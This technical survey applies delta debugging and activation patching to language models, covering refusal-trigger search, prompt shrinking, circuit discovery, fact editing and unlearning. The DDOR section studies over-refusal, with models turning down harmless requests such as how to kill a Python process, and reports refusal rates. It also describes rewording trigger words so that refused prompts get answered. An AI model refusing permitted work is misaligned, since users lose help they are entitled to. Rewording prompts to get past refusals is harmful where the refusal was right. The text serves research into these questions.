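The last two tests show that {3, 6} is 1-minimal. Tests 4 and 11 repeat earlier ones, so a program that stores its results needs only 12 runs. The original ddmin also tests each block on its own, which raises the number of different tests here to 16. The extra tests help when one fragment alone causes the failure, because the search can then halve the input each time and needs at most $2\log_2 n$ tests, or six for eight fragments. In the worst case, ddmin needs $n^2+3n$ tests, or 88.

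The significance of a 1-minimal set depends on three assumptions, which Tao and Xue (2025) set out in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*. Monotonicity means that any set containing a failing set also fails. Unambiguity means that if two sets fail, the set of elements they share also fails. Consistency means that every test has a definite result. Prompts can violate all three assumptions. When monotonicity holds, a 1-minimal set contains no smaller failing set. If it did, adding back all but one of the missing elements would give a set that still fails, which 1-minimality rules out. If unambiguity also holds, there is only one 1-minimal set, because two different ones would share a smaller failing set.

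### Finding the words that trigger a refusal

A model overrefuses when it turns down a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) uses delta debugging to find the words that trigger these refusals. One example is "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" Delta debugging reduces the question to "kill", and the model answers the full question when "kill" is replaced with "terminate".

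DDOR first removes whole sentences and splits the text into words only when one sentence is left, which keeps the shortened prompts readable for as long as possible. After each removal, it sends the remaining text to the model under test, and a small safety model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, classifies the reply as a refusal or not. Three experts checked 400 of these classifications and found six errors, all replies wrongly classified as refusals. A search takes about 11 calls to the model under test for a prompt from XSTest, whose handwritten prompts average about 8 words, and about 18 calls for one from OR-Bench, whose machine-written prompts average 18 words.

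Zhou and colleagues tested six models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma 3 1B. The search often leaves a few separated words rather than a phrase. "How can I create a misleading email for a security awareness training exercise?" shrinks to "create misleading". The triggers they extracted for GPT-5 all concerned safety topics, most often illicit activity and cybersecurity. This suggests that the remaining words are not arbitrary, though OR-Bench prompts are written to look dangerous, so most of their striking words concern such topics anyway.

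They first used the triggers to write new tests. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote harmless prompts around two triggers from the same subject area, and two other models filtered out any that were actually harmful. Starting from OR-Bench, this produced roughly a thousand prompts per model. On average, the models refused 57% of these, compared with 49% of the original OR-Bench prompts. Rewriting whole prompts produced only about a fifth as many tests.

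Qwen3-30B refused 38% of the prompts built on two triggers and 30% of those built on one, the latter being close to its 29% refusal rate on OR-Bench. Each of these triggers had caused a refusal on its own, so monotonicity fails badly here: adding harmless context around a trigger usually prevents the refusal.

Zhou and colleagues also used the triggers to rewrite refused prompts, changing only the trigger or, for comparison, the whole prompt. The table gives averages over the six models. The similarity score compares numerical representations of the original and rewritten prompts, and a score of 1 means they have the same meaning.

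| Prompts | Part rewritten | No longer refused | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | trigger only | 52% | 0.89 |
| OR-Bench | whole prompt | 64% | 0.83 |
| XSTest | trigger only | 86% | 0.80 |
| XSTest | whole prompt | 83% | 0.79 |

On OR-Bench, changing only the trigger preserves more of the meaning but removes fewer refusals. On XSTest it does slightly better on both measures, but the percentages are consistent with each model having refused only about 30 prompts or fewer, so a three-point gap is about one prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that the filter behind OR-Bench lets through 28% of harmful prompts, such as a request to make illicit funds look legitimate, so some of the "repaired" refusals may have been right. They argue that models will still refuse harmful requests after rewording because the requests remain harmful, but they did not test this.

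A trial with Aider, a coding assistant running on GPT-5 mini, gave similar results. Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless programming requests, and rewriting the triggers got it to answer 121 of them. The rewriting happens before the prompt reaches the model, so it doesn't change the model.

### Shrinking prompts that work

ddmin can preserve behaviours other than failures. *Cause reduction* (Groce, Alipour and colleagues, 2015) uses delta debugging to shrink a test while keeping any desired effect. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) applies the same idea to neural networks that analyse source code, removing parts of the code as long as the network's prediction stays the same.

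Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shrank a few-shot prompt, which shows a model worked examples before giving it a task. Their 1,749-character prompt shows how to break down a description of a Python function into numbered requirements and a logical expression. They kept a deletion only if the model still gave the original results on two new tasks. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion weights, each run at two randomness settings, ddmin removed 65% of the characters on average. The requirements and labels such as "C1" survived more often than explanations of how one example related to the next.

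Different models needed different parts of the prompt. The prompt shortened for Gemma 2 9B worked well in all five other models, but one shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B produced no usable output in any of them. A minimal prompt is therefore specific to the model it was shortened for. The demonstration covered only one prompt and two tasks.

*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies ddmin to skills, files of instructions that a coding agent loads when a task requires them. The agent chooses a skill by reading its short description. SkillReducer splits the description into clauses and removes those that the choice does not depend on. Running the real agent for every test would be slow, so a stand-in model chooses between the skill, four similar ones and a confusing decoy. The descriptions became 48% shorter on average, but many of the originals were missing or very short. For those,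 the researchers measured the saving against a description that a model had just written.

They then tested the shortened descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of 600 skills, 252 still loaded for the same requests, 245 did so only after SkillReducer had put clauses back, and 39 needed their original description. The remaining 64 did not load even with the original. The quick oracle had therefore accepted too much cutting for more than half of the skills that could load. The second check corrected this, but it required running Claude Code on every skill.

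### When the same prompt gets different answers

A search that tests each prompt only once can go wrong, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In the eight-fragment example, ten of the fourteen tests should end in an answer. If the model refused each of those ten shortened prompts 10% of the time, the chance of at least one misleading refusal would be $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The search never restores what it has removed, so after a misleading refusal it would continue with a prompt that the model answers 90% of the time.

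Zhou and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the system should always pick the highest-scoring token. *BT-APE* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt writing, warns that identical prompts can still give different outputs at that setting, because the hardware's calculations and the way a provider groups requests can vary. To work around this, it runs each prompt three times and takes the majority answer. In the example, this would lower the chance of a misleading verdict to 25% and triple the number of calls.

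Groce and Holmes, in *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python*, compare the problem to publication bias in science. A search that tries thousands of candidates and keeps only positive results will keep some flukes. They run each candidate ten times and, if it fails often enough, repeat the batch until ten batches in a row have met that threshold. The first batch eliminates most bad candidates.

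They tried this on a 287-step test of a Python database library that behaved inconsistently about half the time, and they wanted to preserve that inconsistency. Ordinary delta debugging took 38 seconds and left a test that was inconsistent only 24% of the time. Running every candidate 100 times took over 2,000 seconds and did even worse. The batches of ten took just over 600 seconds and left a 14-step test that was inconsistent more often. On the eight-fragment prompt, the method would need about 500 calls instead of 14, because each of the four successful removals would take 100 calls and each of the ten others at least 10.

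Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, apply delta debugging to lifts and robots, including a robot arm controlled by a neural network that starts from random noise. They group the failures from repeated runs by type, then accept a shorter input only if it reproduces the chosen type often enough. A faster version shrinks the input on provisional evidence and returns to a stored input if a later statistical check fails. They do not claim that the result is 1-minimal, because another run of the search may accept different deletions.

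Their shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals did, whereas Groce and Holmes often saw failures become rarer. Both results are possible because removing a part that sometimes prevents the failure makes the failure more frequent, while removing one that contributes to it makes it less frequent. A prompt can contain both kinds of words, so only repeated runs of the shortened prompt can show which effect was larger. Alfageeh and colleagues accepted a deletion only if both of two runs gave the right output, and marked it "unresolved" if the runs differed. Even so, when they ran each final prompt ten times at the higher randomness setting, only three of the six models gave the right output every time.

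"Probabilistic" delta debugging can also refer to Tao and Xue's method, which uses earlier tests to estimate how far monotonicity holds, then skips tests that would probably not reproduce the failure. Adding it to an existing program-shrinking tool cut processing time by 59%. On prompts it could save calls, but it does not correct for random outputs, so one accidental answer might lead it to skip a combination of words that triggers the refusal.

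### When the shorter prompt fails for another reason

Deleting words changes what a prompt asks for. In the e-mail example, the words about security training make the request harmless. Without them, a refusal could be correct, so the search may shorten a wrongly refused prompt into one that the model should refuse. DDOR's judge cannot detect this change because it checks only whether the model refused.

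This problem is milder for programs. When Zeller shrank a C program that crashed the GNU compiler, many deletions left invalid C, which the compiler rejected. A language model, however, responds to almost any string of words. Cutting at natural boundaries helps, as DDOR does with sentences and SkillReducer does with clauses. But larger pieces leave more irrelevant words in the result, and SkillReducer also needs another model to find the clauses.

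Even a valid shorter input may fail for a different reason. *SEDCoT* (2026), a paper on translating COBOL programs, gives an example in which one branch of a program crashes on "abc" and another on "ab". Delta debugging shortens "abc" to "ab", which no longer reaches the branch that caused the original crash. SEDCoT therefore has a language model first try to repair the program using the full input, and shrinks the input only for the last attempt. The drawback is that the earlier attempts must work with long, cluttered inputs.

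Zeller's remedy for ordinary programs was a stricter oracle. He fed 1,000 random characters to the text formatter NROFF, which crashed, and ddmin cut them to two or three. He then required the backtrace, the list of functions active at the crash, to match the original. This left more than fifty characters, and the search took 3,547 tests instead of 55. A refusal has no backtrace, and refusals with different causes may use the same words. The closest check in DDOR is to rewrite the trigger inside the full prompt and see whether the refusal disappears, which takes one rewrite and one more call.

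That check failed for almost half the OR-Bench prompts. Some of the new wording may also have been objectionable, or the prompt may have had a second trigger. DDOR returns only one trigger per prompt. It tries to remove blocks from the front first, so it tends to keep the later of two independent triggers. Finding every trigger could take an enormous number of calls. For programs, Zeller's solution was to fix the first cause, test again, and start a new search if the failure persisted. For an OR-Bench prompt, each further round would take about 18 calls, not counting repeated calls to account for randomness.

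### What a minimal trigger establishes

If the refusal is repeatable, a minimal trigger is sufficient on its own to cause a refusal, and every word in it is necessary for that. It is not sufficient in every context, since Qwen3-30B answered most of the single-trigger prompts. If the model also answers the full prompt when the trigger is replaced, that is good evidence that the trigger contributed to the original refusal.

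The search doesn't locate a fault in the model. "Kill" is an ordinary word for stopping a process, and the person who typed it made no mistake. The refusal may come from a separate safety filter, from fine-tuning data with too few harmless uses of the word, or from a reward that favoured caution, and the search could return "kill" in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to examine the training or the network, for instance by comparing activations on the "kill" and "terminate" versions of the question, which differ by one word and get different answers.

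## Swapping internal states between a good run and a bad run

A network's activations on the "kill" and "terminate" questions would differ almost everywhere, because changing one word alters nearly every number the network computes after it. Most of those differences have nothing to do with the refusal. Programmers have the same problem when they compare the memory of a failing program with that of a working one. They solve it by copying some values from one run into the other, letting the program continue, and checking whether the failure appears.

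### Cause-effect chains in programs

Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, studied a version of the GNU C compiler that crashed on a ten-line program but compiled it normally without the characters `+ 1.0`. He ran the compiler on both programs, paused the two runs at the same point and compared everything in memory. Halfway through the compilation, 871 items differed.

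Zeller's tool then searched these differences with a variant of delta debugging. The variant starts with a passing set and a failing set and moves them towards each other until only a small difference remains, whereas ddmin shrinks a single failing set. The tool first copied 436 of the differences from the failing run into the working one. The compiler stopped with an error about inconsistent data, which counts as neither a pass nor the original failure, so the tool tried smaller groups. After 44 tests, one difference was left, an addition node in the tree that represents the program being compiled. When the tool searched the state shortly before the crash, it reduced 1,224 differences to one in 15 tests. That difference was a pointer that made part of the tree loop back on itself.

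These results form a cause-effect chain. The text `+ 1.0` led to an extra addition node, the node led to a loop in the tree, and the compiler followed the loop until it crashed. The experiments show that each step caused the next, but they cannot show which step is wrong. Zeller judged that himself. A compiler should create an addition node when it reads a plus sign, but the tree should never contain a loop, so he searched between those two points and found seven lines of code that used one piece of the tree in two places.

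Cleve and Zeller (2005), in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, automated the choice of where to look by searching for cause transitions, the moments when one variable stops being the cause of the failure and another takes over. Their example is a small sorting program that correctly prints 7 8 9 when given 9, 8 and 7, but prints 0 11 when given 11 and 14. At the start of the sorting function, the cause is the variable `a[2]`. Changing it from 7 to 0 in the good run puts a wrong zero in the output, and changing it from 0 to 7 in the bad run removes the zero.

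The list has only two elements in the bad run, so `a[2]` lies beyond its end and its value shouldn't matter. It matters because the program passes the sorting function a length that is one too large. Before that call, the cause of the failure is `argc`, the number of arguments, and after it the cause is `a[2]`. This transition happens at the line that contains the defect.

Cleve and Zeller tested the method on 129 faulty versions of seven small C programs, each with one planted defect. In 26% of them, a programmer starting from the cause transitions would have to read at most a tenth of the program to reach the defect. The best earlier method on these programs, which compares the lines that ran in a failing test with those in the most similar passing test, achieved this in 17%. The comparison did not include Tarantula or Ochiai. The results show that testing causes can help locate defects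 as well as explain failures, although cause transitions identified the exact defect in only 5% of cases.

### The same experiment on a network

Activation patching, which researchers also call causal tracing or interchange intervention, matches Zeller's experiment step by step:

| Step | Compiler | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose two runs | a program with and without `+ 1.0` | a question with "kill" and with "terminate" |
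| Find the same point in both | same line of code, same functions active | same layer, same token position |
| Copy part of the state | values of variables | activations |
| Continue and observe | crash, normal exit or something else | scores for the next token |

The last step usually yields a number rather than a verdict. Let $m$ be the logit of "Sorry", which would begin a refusal, minus the logit of "Use", which would begin an answer. The share of the difference that a patch carries over is

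$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{pass}}}{m_{\text{fail}} - m_{\text{pass}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 3 on the "kill" question and −2 on the "terminate" question, and a researcher copies activations from the first run into the second. The table includes attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token's position to another.

| Copied from the "kill" run | $m$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
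| nothing | −2 | 0 |
| layer 10, at the verb | 2 | 0.8 |
| head A in layer 14 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| head B in layer 14 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| heads A and B together | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Patching head A alone makes "Sorry" the more likely word. Patching both heads together accounts for 0.7 of the difference, while their separate shares add up to only 0.6, so patching them one at a time misses part of their combined effect. Copying a head's state in the other direction, from the "terminate" run into the "kill" run, tests whether the refusal depends on that head. As with `a[2]`, a full diagnosis needs both directions.

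Patching tests whether a neuron influences the answer, which a suspiciousness score does not show. If a neuron responds to the word "kill" but has no influence on the answer, copying its activation leaves $m$ at −2. However, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the measure or the way of producing the second run can lead to different conclusions about which components matter.

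Impossible states are also harder to detect in a network than in a compiler. When Zeller copied an impossible combination of values, the compiler often stopped, and the search discarded that test. A network turns any activations into scores for the next token, so an impossible state still produces a normal-looking answer.

### Searching for a circuit

Patching one component at a time is slow, and many behaviours depend on several. A circuit is a set of components and connections that can produce a behaviour while the rest of the network runs on values from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC, a program from 2023, was an early automatic search for circuits. It starts with every connection and works backwards from the output. At each connection $e$ it swaps in the value from the other prompt, and makes the swap permanent if

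$$D(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{C\setminus e}) - D(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{C}) < \tau$$

Here $C$ is the circuit so far, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the circuit gives every next token the same probability as the full model. The threshold $\tau$ sets how much damage a single deletion may do. In one test, ACDC had to recover a circuit that researchers had already worked out by hand. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, uses this circuit to complete a span of years with a later year. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, including all five types of component in the known circuit.

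Like ddmin, ACDC deletes parts and keeps each deletion that preserves the behaviour. But it tests connections one at a time, which takes about 32,000 tests here. Delta debugging starts with large blocks, and by Cleve and Zeller's best-case formula it could isolate 68 relevant items among 32,000 in about 2,000 tests. ACDC also goes through the network only once. A connection it keeps early may become unnecessary after later deletions, so the result is not guaranteed to be 1-minimal. Each deletion may also weaken the behaviour slightly, and the damage from thousands of deletions can add up, whereas ddmin checks for the complete failure in every test.

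Newer methods avoid running most of the tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every swap from gradients, much as OpenAI's researchers estimated the effects of SAE features. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. *MechRL* (2026) describes an agent that learns from twelve behaviours how to delete connections, and can then find circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search. Most of these methods still need matched pairs of prompts. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for this work, building these pairs is the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely to a few standard tasks. Zeller listed the same limitation for programs, since his method always needs a second run that works.

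### How well the searches do

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, scores circuit-finding methods in two ways. The first, for ordinary language models whose true circuits are unknown, averages the recovered share's distance from 1 across circuits of ten sizes. The second uses a small model trained to use a circuit the researchers specified, and tests whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. On this second test, a perfect score is 1 and guessing should give 0.5.

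In one task, indirect object identification, the model must predict the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should be "Mary". The hardest task, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B (lower is better) |
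|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Exact patching does badly on the known circuit, even though EAP is only an approximation of exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slower, and it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing several together.

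The bottom row bears on the claim that patching finds causes. Information flow routes involve no swapping and rank connections by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input. This method does far worse than EAP-IG on ordinary models but equally well on the known circuit. The scores for ordinary models come from patching, which favours methods built on patching. The scoring may therefore explain part of the gap, though one small model with a known circuit is too little evidence to settle this.

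Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether circuits with better divergence scores also match the model's answers more often on new prompts. They compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method. In four tasks on ordinary language models, the better-scoring circuit matched the model less often in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, though usually by only one or two percentage points. The errors grew when the researchers replaced the missing signals with zeros instead of values from another prompt. When they used zeros to score edited versions of the circuit for comparing years, the better-scoring version matched the model less often in 53% of pairs, by an average of 26 points.

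Geng and colleagues then took 100 of the wrong choices and restored to both circuits some of the signals they would have received in the intact model. In 96 cases, this made the better circuit score higher, including on new prompts. This is good evidence that the replacement values, and not only the search, distort the result. However, they also measured the circuits' answers while patching, so their standard of "better" is subject to the same distortion.

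The circuit found for a behaviour can also depend on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the prompts can yield a substantially different circuit for the same behaviour. This is a reason to distrust the circuit, just as a programmer would distrust a debugger that pointed to a different function whenever an error report was reworded.

### Tracing a wrong answer

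These benchmarks mostly test how a model gets things right, while debugging starts from something it got wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits on both right and wrong answers in the task with the two names. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. Four circuits, one found by hand and three by automatic methods, matched the model's answer on 97% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. On most of the model's errors, these circuits gave the right name, so someone using one to debug the model would usually find that leaving out the other parts had also removed the failure.

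Zhang and colleagues looked for what the handmade circuit was missing by adding attention heads to it, each at particular positions in the sentence. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75% of the errors in a new set of prompts, up from 14%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues then traced 137 newly reproduced errors by patching. The original circuit contains inhibition heads, which help the model avoid repeating the giver's name, and name-mover heads, which copy a name into the answer. Feeding the inhibition heads' output from the enlarged circuit to the name movers in the original produced the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases. To find where the altered signal came from, they replaced the information from the sentence's object, such as "bone", in the enlarged circuit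 with what the model computes for "snack". That restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the swap but held the inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

This is a cause-effect chain in Zeller's sense. In many of the errors, the object word changes the inhibition signal, the signal directs the name movers to the giver, and the model writes the giver's name. Ranking the heads by activity could have flagged any of them, but it could not have shown their order or that one acts through another. The chain doesn't show which property of "bone" causes the errors. It also doesn't settle which part is defective, since the name movers respond to the signal as they always do.

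Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, map a chain like this for a single prompt. Researchers first train a substitute for some of the model's layers. The substitute computes with sparse features, similar to those of an SAE. They then calculate how much each feature that is active on the prompt contributes to later features and to the answer. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph leads from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

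Compared with the circuits from ACDC or EAP, these graphs have steps that a person can read, and each graph needs only one prompt. But a graph describes the substitute, so researchers have to confirm each step by patching the original model. That confirmation may be doubtful if the patch is too strong. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some of these experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

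### States that neither run would produce

Mixing two runs can create a situation that occurs in neither, in a program as well as in a network. Sumner and Zhang (2013), in *Comparative Causality*, give this example:

```python
if y > 1 and z < 6:
    y = 5
else:
    y = y + 1
print(y)
```

The good run has `y = 1` and `z = 3` and prints 2. The bad run has `y = 2` and `z = 6` and prints 3. Both take the `else` branch, so only `y` explains the difference. But copying `y = 2` into the good run makes the condition true, because `z` is still 3, and the program prints 5. Delta debugging therefore reports that the failure needs both `y` and `z`, even though `z` had nothing to do with it. Because of mixed states like this, the method gave misleading results for 11 of 15 real bugs in tar, grep and make.

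Grant and colleagues show that it is hard to swap part of a network's internal state between runs without producing activations that don't occur normally. Suppose that a model's normal activations, reduced to two numbers, all lie within a circle of radius $r$ around zero. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They also found that three common techniques produce abnormal activations in actual language models. These are harmless if the abnormal part doesn't affect later layers, but they are misleading if it activates a route through the network that the model never uses by itself and that route happens to produce the expected answer.

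*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted such routes in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. Each route is inactive on all the test prompts and becomes active only when a patch pushes the model's internal values past their normal range. Liu and Chen could tell exactly which patches had depended on the routes by switching the routes off.

The most vulnerable patches came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which direction in activation space to swap to produce the expected change, such as "he" to "she", rather than copying a given neuron. On the "he"/"she" task, when the planted routes drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on those routes. The training rewards any direction that works, even if it works for the wrong reason. Simple measures of how unusual the patched activation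 looks did worse than guessing at identifying these cases.

Liu and Chen did better by rerunning the patched model while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer. If the answer weakens, it depended on abnormal activity. Sumner and Zhang use a similar rule for programs. After the swap, the program may only take branches that at least one of the original runs took. With this rule and a better choice of candidate variables, their method found the root cause in 11 of the 15 bugs, compared with 4 for delta debugging.

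The network version is less reliable because a group of neurons can be in an abnormal combination even when each neuron is within its usual range, whereas a program either takes a branch or doesn't. When Liu and Chen planted routes that used such combinations, their basic test often did little better than chance on the three larger models, and refinements helped only in some cases.

How often this happens in ordinary models is uncertain. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one deliberately difficult setting, where Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real information. The low figures are reassuring for plain patching, but the test misses abnormal combinations of individually normal values, so the true rates could be higher.

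### Backup components

GPT-2 small also has heads that copy names mainly when the usual name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues, who worked out the circuit for the name task by hand, called them backup name movers. Judging a component by removing it is risky because heads like these can compensate for the loss.

Suppose that head A writes the correct name and that head B does so only if A fails. Removing either head alone changes nothing, because the other still writes the name, so testing each head separately would miss both. ACDC would delete whichever head it tested first and keep the other, so its circuit might include B, the backup, and leave out A, which normally writes the name. Testing pairs would reveal the backup, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and its 32,000 connections form about half a billion.

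Redundant code causes the same problem in software. If a program reads a saved copy whenever its database is unavailable, disconnecting the database may not change the output. A programmer can usually find the fallback by reading the code, and a log can record that it ran. Nobody wrote the fallback in a network, and researchers can find it only by experiment. A partial remedy is to insert an output instead of removing one. If a researcher copies A's output from a good run into a bad run where neither head provides the correct name, A's contribution becomes visible, and B has no missing output to replace.

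### Choosing what to swap

Zeller expected his method to work best on programs with a good separation of concerns, where only a few variables control any one behaviour. He warned that it may fail to narrow the difference in numerical programs, where a large part of the state can affect the outcome. A neural network is a numerical program, and superposition makes the problem worse, because copying one neuron's value can partly swap many concepts at once. Programmers sometimes pack several yes-or-no settings into one number to save memory, but they have a list of which digit means what, and a neural network doesn't come with one.

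Mueller and colleagues tested which units best isolate a concept. One test uses the carried 1 in addition, which is needed for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. If a researcher swaps only the carry from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Swapping too much would bring in other parts of the second sum. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer when the swap was made in the best layer, both for this test and for one that swaps the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question.

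| Units swapped | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 43% | 58% | 80% | 82% |
| Selected SAE features | 44% | 55% | 70% | 67% |
| Directions learned by DAS | 35% | 65% | 88% | 84% |

SAE features are no better than neurons at isolating the carry, and they are clearly worse at isolating the position. No choice of units isolates the carry well. This may mean that the methods fail to separate it, or that the models don't add by carrying in the way the test assumes.

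DAS has the best result in three of the four columns, partly because it learns its directions from examples of the intended outcome. The same training led it to the planted routes in Liu and Chen's experiment. A researcher who uses DAS to locate a fault therefore also needs to check that the later layers behave normally after the swap. Copying a ready-made neuron or feature is less likely to find a shortcut but more likely to move several concepts at once.

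## Whether finding a fault leads to a repair

Programmers look for the location of a fault because they usually make the repair there. In the markup function, the missing parentheses belong on the line with the wrong condition. Activation patching also gives a location, but it finds a part of the network that carries information towards the answer. Changing the weights there may or may not be a good way to change the answer. Researchers first tested this on networks' recall of facts.

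### Editing a fact where the model stores it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts, such as the country a university is in, that the language model GPT-J (6 billion weights) gets right. To locate a fact in the model, they added random noise to the numbers that represent its subject, which made the right answer less likely. They then copied activations from the normal run back into five neighbouring layers at a time. A layer's tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores.

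Next, they used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They tried this in nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

If a fact is best edited where the model stores it, a larger tracing effect should go with a higher edit score. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers are better to edit than others, but tracing a particular fact doesn't help to choose the layer.

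In this test, ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three more editing methods and four more tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer from the noisy input, which is almost the same experiment as tracing.

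Their explanation is that a network builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. A programmer can likewise correct a wrong total just before the program prints it, even if the defect is far from that line, but any other part of the program that uses the total will still get the wrong value.

Later studies found a closer link in some cases. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of one such model, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33. These figures compare layers, so they do not show whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit it. *Behemoth* (2026) reports that activation patching identified the layers where ROME worked best, but missed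 the last layers, where fine-tuning did the least damage to other knowledge. The best place for an edit can therefore depend on the editing method, unlike the location of a defective line of code, which is the same however the programmer rewrites it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the reverse question of whether a successful edit proves that the location was right. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, they picked the 16 whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of correction at 16 random heads did much less. But when they trained the correction to be as effective as possible, random heads often worked just as well as the selected ones. When they edited one head at a time, five of 24 randomly chosen heads each produced the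 full effect. A weak correction may therefore make a location look special when a better correction would work in many places.

### Deleting information and hiding it

Location may matter more when the aim is to remove something from a model. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares switching off parts that causal tests had linked to hazardous knowledge with switching off the same number of random parts. When few parts were switched off, choosing the linked ones usually lowered the model's score on questions about that knowledge much more. With larger numbers, the random choices included more of the relevant parts and the gap narrowed.

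In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew which weights held particular information. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, divided the people into six groups, and trained each group's details into its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used three existing methods to try to make the models forget half of the groups. They measured the chance that a method's changes gave a higher score to a weight holding the unwanted details than to one that did not. The best method, SimNPO, reached 0.515, where guessing gives 0.5. It still suppressed the details almost as well as a comparison method that was given the right weights.

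The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models briefly on other people's details and asked again. E-mail addresses came back least often after the repair in the right weights, while two of the three existing methods let many return. So a model can stop giving an answer while the information that produces it remains in the weights. Knowing the location gave no advantage over SimNPO on phone numbers and driving-licence numbers. The researchers also scattered the details over random individual weights, where they may be harder to find than information a model has stored in the ordinary way.

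### Planted faults in 42 networks

In all these experiments, the researcher already knew what to change. Faro and colleagues, whose digit classifier with mirrored units appeared earlier, built their benchmark to test the whole task of debugging, from an unexplained low score to a repair. They had an AI agent plant two or three faults in each of 42 public networks, changing at most 3% of the weights. Seventeen handle language, 13 classify images, and 12 do other tasks, such as processing speech or estimating depth in pictures. The largest has 230 million weights.

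The faults move weights, reorder them or change their signs without deleting anything, so an exact repair always exists. A set of faults was accepted only if the weights still looked normal and simple workarounds, such as removing the damaged part, recovered less than half of the lost performance.

A second agent then had 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, each of which runs the network on a batch of examples. It could read all the weights and edit up to 3% of them, but it could not train the network or calculate gradients. Nobody told it that the network was damaged. It knew only the network's score and the score of "another network with the same architecture", which was in fact the undamaged original. Faro and colleagues scored the result on hidden examples:

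$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{modified}}{\text{original} - \text{modified}}$$

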